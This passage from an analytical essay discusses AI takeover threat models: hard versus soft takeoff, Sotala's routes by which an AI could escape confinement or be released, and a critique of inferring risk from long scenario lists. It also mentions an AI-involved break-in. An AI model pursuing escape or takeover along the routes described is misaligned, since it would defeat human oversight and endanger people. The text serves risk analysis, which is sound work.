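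Barrett and Baum distinguish a "hard takeoff", which is too fast for humans to intervene, from a "soft takeoff", which leaves them time. If a hard takeoff is likely, developers have to make the AI safe before it begins, because they will not be able to correct it afterwards. The two dangers may also combine. Sotala notes that an AI that had slowly gained a lot of power could still find a way to make itself far more powerful. By then it might already be running banks and power stations.

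How fast an AI takes over is separate from how it gets out of confinement. Sotala's table lists the two in different rows, so it allows for a classic takeover that differs only in that the owner releases the AI. If customers have already connected an AI to their computers when it becomes a superintelligence, it does not have to escape.

A barrier would matter much more if the rapid growth happened inside a laboratory, before anyone had sold the AI. An unreleased model carried out most of the July 2026 break-in, so release is not always the first way an AI gets out. People who expect a fast takeover therefore have more reason to invest in confinement than people who expect a gradual one, even if neither group thinks confinement will be enough.

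### Whether a longer list means a greater risk

Some sceptics think the disjunctive argument makes the danger look larger than it is. In the LessWrong discussion of Sotala's 2016 posts, one commenter said Sotala had left out many things that must happen in a certain way, and everything people could do to stop them. The commenter compared this to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws a punch and then stands frozen while the teacher shows how to respond.

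The commenter argued that an AGI could suffer ordinary engineering faults, such as a crash, corrupted memory, or two processes blocking each other. Its first attempt to break out would have to avoid every such fault, or else the people running it would have to repair it and switch it back on. The commenter refused to consider that they might repair it, and called a first attempt without faults "highly conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right at once.

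Sotala asked whether the commenter was assuming that only one AGI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not take control while still in its box. This is a good answer to the point about crashes, because a company that wants to use an AI will repair it and switch it back on, as it would with any other product. A fault that would ruin an escape would therefore only interrupt a voluntary release.

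His answer about human intervention is less complete. He said that the usual way to find remedies is to first work out what would happen without them. That is a sensible way to study the problem, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A forecast also has to account for the remedies, as Carlsmith's does when he gives only a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

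The length of the list is not evidence of danger either. Sotala's full table splits some of the alternatives further, giving nine sources of capability and nine ways of becoming able to act. With two levels of advantage and either one or several AIs, this makes 324 combinations, before counting the different points at which an AI might turn against people. Many of these are variations on the same scenario. Six of the nine ways of becoming able to act are kinds of voluntary release and only two are kinds of escape, but this is because Sotala divided release more finely, and it does not make release three times as likely.

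Other lists have the same problem. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios and concludes from the length of its list that AI safety has no simple solution. That may be true, but several of the scenarios could share a cause that one measure would remove. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds the categories in broad surveys of these risks fairly subjective. One survey it describes lists two pathways to disaster, and another lists six types of risk.

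Splitting a risk into more pieces can push an estimate up or down. Suppose someone is reluctant to call anything less than 10% or more than 90% likely. If you show them ten independent routes to a catastrophe, their answers will imply a chance of at least 65% that one or more occurs. If you show them a chain of ten necessary steps, their answers will imply a chance of at most 35%. They could give both estimates for the same event without noticing the contradiction.

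Carlsmith discusses how a long chain of premises can make a conclusion seem too unlikely. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too little probability. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. But an argument with very few premises can hide how many things it requires, and a short list of routes can leave out the one that matters. Another commenter on Sotala's posts imagined a computer that helps a terrorist design a virus. The computer pursues no goals and stays confined, and nobody treats it as an authority, so it fits none of the three routes.

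A third commenter asked Sotala for a similar map of the ways AI could go right. He replied that his 2015 survey with Yampolskiy could be read that way, since it lists many proposals that might each succeed. In the example with three routes, a 68% chance that at least one opens is the same as a 32% chance that none does, so the choice between the two descriptions should not change anyone's view.

Carlsmith reduced the six premises behind his own estimate to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote the argument in terms of how things might go well. He did not think this did much to remove possible biases, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.
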